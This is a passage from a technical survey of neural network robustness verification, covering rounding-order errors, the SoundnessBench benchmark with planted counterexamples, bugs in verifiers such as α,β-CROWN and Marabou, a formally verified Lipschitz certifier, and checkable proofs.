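Even a verifier that rounds carefully can miss the deployed program's output, because its bounds cover only one order of additions and the program may use another. For example, $(1 + 1) + 2^{53}$ is exactly $2^{53} + 2$, so interval arithmetic returns that single value. A program that computes $(2^{53} + 1) + 1$ gets $2^{53}$, which is outside the interval. Exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help either, since the deployed program still rounds. To be safe in every environment, a verifier would need to find the lowest result that any order can give, which Szász and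 colleagues suspect is NP-hard.

They recommend verifying the program as deployed, preferably in an environment that always uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding rule. Bound propagation that follows the same steps is then sound. They don't provide a verifier that does this.

These results are a good reason not to trust a certificate for a network from an unknown source. They are much weaker evidence against certificates for ordinary networks, because an attacker has to design the backdoor. The failures on the third order network are also only potential, since it behaved normally in all eight environments.

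### Hidden counterexamples and software bugs

A verifier can also be wrong because of a programming error, which may go unnoticed on benchmarks without known answers. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore trained networks to have deliberately planted counterexamples.

For each chosen input, they picked a random point near the edge of the perturbation ball and trained the network with two goals:

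- **Misclassify the planted point.** They aimed for only a small lead for the wrong class, because a large one made the point easier for attacks to find.
- **Resist attacks elsewhere in the ball.** Training against each new attack tended to undo the effect of earlier training, so they reused the attack points from the latest 300 rounds.

Planted counterexamples were kept only if they went undetected by AutoAttack and by projected gradient descent with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. In the two networks where the distance was measured, the planted points were on average less than 0.001 from a correctly classified input. Other inputs had no planted counterexamples, so that developers couldn't assume that every instance was non-robust.

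Three of the four verifiers tested wrongly certified some of the non-robust instances as robust. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did so on two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of values with its average. When splitting neurons, both tools wrongly certified all ten instances on these networks. The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly certified 29 of 30 instances on two vision transformers and a network with a different activation function. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no such errors.

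The pooling errors came from a library that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT share. It treated each pooling window as starting where the previous one ends, which wasn't true of these networks. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they use the same code. The library's developers have since fixed the error, but the cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown. Passing the test is limited evidence that a verifier is correct, because the tools left most of the planted instances undecided, and a verifier can't give a wrong answer on an instance where it times out.

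In the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT received eight penalties on a later version of this benchmark and α,β-CROWN received one. The results don't show how many of these were for false proofs, since tools are also penalized for a missing counterexample file. Vibecheck, which Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe made by "vibe coding" (having an AI model write the program), came second overall and received no penalties on the regular track.

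### Certifiers with verified code

A formal proof about a verifier's own code can rule out programming errors. For a mature verifier this would be close to infeasible, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), but a Lipschitz certifier is small enough. Before writing theirs in Dafny, James Tobler, Hira Taqdees Syeda and Toby Murray examined the code that Leino and colleagues had published. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, they report several errors:

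- They repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next, which doesn't change the network's answers. The code then computed a Lipschitz constant that was far too small. It reported 98.42 percent of MNIST test images as correctly classified and robust at a Euclidean radius of 1.58, but attacks found counterexamples for 8,682 of the images it had certified.
- The code certified any output in which all the logits were equal, although the slightest change can break a tie.
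- The code estimated the constants with power iteration, which can return a value below the true one.

The verified certifier uses exact fractions and a method that approaches the constant from above. This is slow. Murray reports tens of hours for the first layer of a CIFAR-10 network, though the certifier has to run this computation only once per network.

The certifier's Dafny proof still assumes that the network's own arithmetic is exact. Murray found false certificates from this certifier on three ordinary image classifiers, but only at radii of about two millionths or less. At the usual radii, his attacks refuted none of the certificates for the test images.

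He then added a million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted the effect in the next layer, much like the $2^{25}$ in the earlier example. The network's accuracy barely changed, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. Attacks refuted 24 of these certificates. With the same change, attacks refuted 204 certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10.

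### Allowing for rounding, and what it costs

The usual defence against rounding errors is outward rounding, in which the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT does this for its own calculations. A verifier needs a further allowance to cover rounding in the network's calculations. ERAN, a verifier that includes DeepPoly, adds one for each multiplication, and these allowances can grow from layer to layer.

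Murray's 2026 method adds the allowance to a Lipschitz certificate instead. The program has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can change its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. He therefore keeps the constant $L$ of the exact network and requires

$$m(x) > L\epsilon + E_0 + E_\epsilon,$$

where $E_0$ bounds the effect of rounding on the margin at the input itself and $E_\epsilon$ bounds it everywhere in the ball. In the two-neuron network with $\epsilon = 1.2$, $L\epsilon$ is 2.4, so the certificate is valid only if the two errors add up to less than 0.1.

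The table gives the percentage of test images that each method classified correctly and certified, first assuming exact arithmetic and then allowing for single precision. EMNIST is a collection of handwritten characters.

| Dataset | Lipschitz, exact | Lipschitz, single | DeepPoly, exact | DeepPoly, single |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.4 | 95.3 | 97.1 | 96.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.5 | 79.1 | 49.4 | 17.5 |
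| CIFAR-10 | 36.0 | 27.5 | 41.3 | 3.0 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.4 | 75.0 | 74.5 | 52.1 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.3 | 70.1 | 54.5 | 0.7 |

The Lipschitz figures for single precision use an extra run in double precision to measure part of the rounding error. Without that run, the CIFAR-10 figure falls to 17.0 percent. The comparison favors DeepPoly, because its figures leave out some of the rounding and cover only a box inside the Euclidean ball. Murray's method took 5 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, compared with 92 to 547 milliseconds for DeepPoly on a graphics processor.

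Neither method lost any certificates when it allowed for rounding in double precision, but neither could certify anything in half precision (16 bits). Murray's certifier correctly rejected every image for the networks with the added million. He checked the theory with a proof assistant, but not the Python program that implements it, and the theory doesn't cover hardware that rounds in nonstandard ways.

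### Proofs that a separate program can check

A verifier doesn't need to be free of bugs if it provides evidence that a much simpler program can check. For a non-robust input, the counterexample is enough. For a robust one, *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a proof that reproduces the verifier's tree of case splits and gives, for each leaf, a list of numbers that the simpler program can use to confirm that the leaf contains no counterexample.

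Suppose that any counterexample in a leaf must satisfy the linear constraints $Ax \le b$. The numbers $\lambda$ are weights for adding these constraints together. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) lists what the checker has to confirm:

$$\lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda^\top A = 0, \qquad \lambda^\top b < 0.$$

If all three hold, the constraints imply that 0 is at most a negative number, so no input satisfies them. In the two-neuron network with $\epsilon = 1$ and both neurons active, a counterexample needs $-2x_1 \le -2.5$ and $x_1 \le 1$. Adding the first constraint to twice the second gives $0 \le -0.5$, which is impossible. The checker uses exact fractions, so it will reject a false proof caused by rounding in the verifier. However, the proof applies to the network computed in exact arithmetic, not to the program that runs.

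Marabou can produce such proofs and has its own checker, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). Researchers have also written a checker and proved its code correct. The main limitation is scale. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that existing proof-producing tools can't use abstraction, which speeds up verification by replacing the network with a simpler one. It proposes proving separately that the simpler network has the property and that its possible outputs include all those of the original. The organisers of the 2026 competition call mandatory proofs a longer-term goal, so robustness claims there still depend on trusting the tool.

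### What a correct certificate covers

Even a certificate free of numerical and programming errors covers only the stated perturbations of the stated input. It doesn't cover the next photograph from the same camera, or other kinds of small changes to the same photograph. A person would hardly notice if an image shifted sideways by one pixel, but if the image has a sharp edge between black and white, the shift changes some brightness values by the full 255 steps. A certificate for changes of up to eight steps doesn't cover such a shift.

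Specifications can describe more realistic changes, but they still have limits. One benchmark in the 2026 competition covers small camera movements, for example up to 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees. Another uses a generative model to distort handwritten digits, so its certificates apply only to distortions that the model can produce. A third generates rewordings of a sentence, converts each to a list of numbers and verifies the smallest box that contains them all, though this box may exclude other rewordings.
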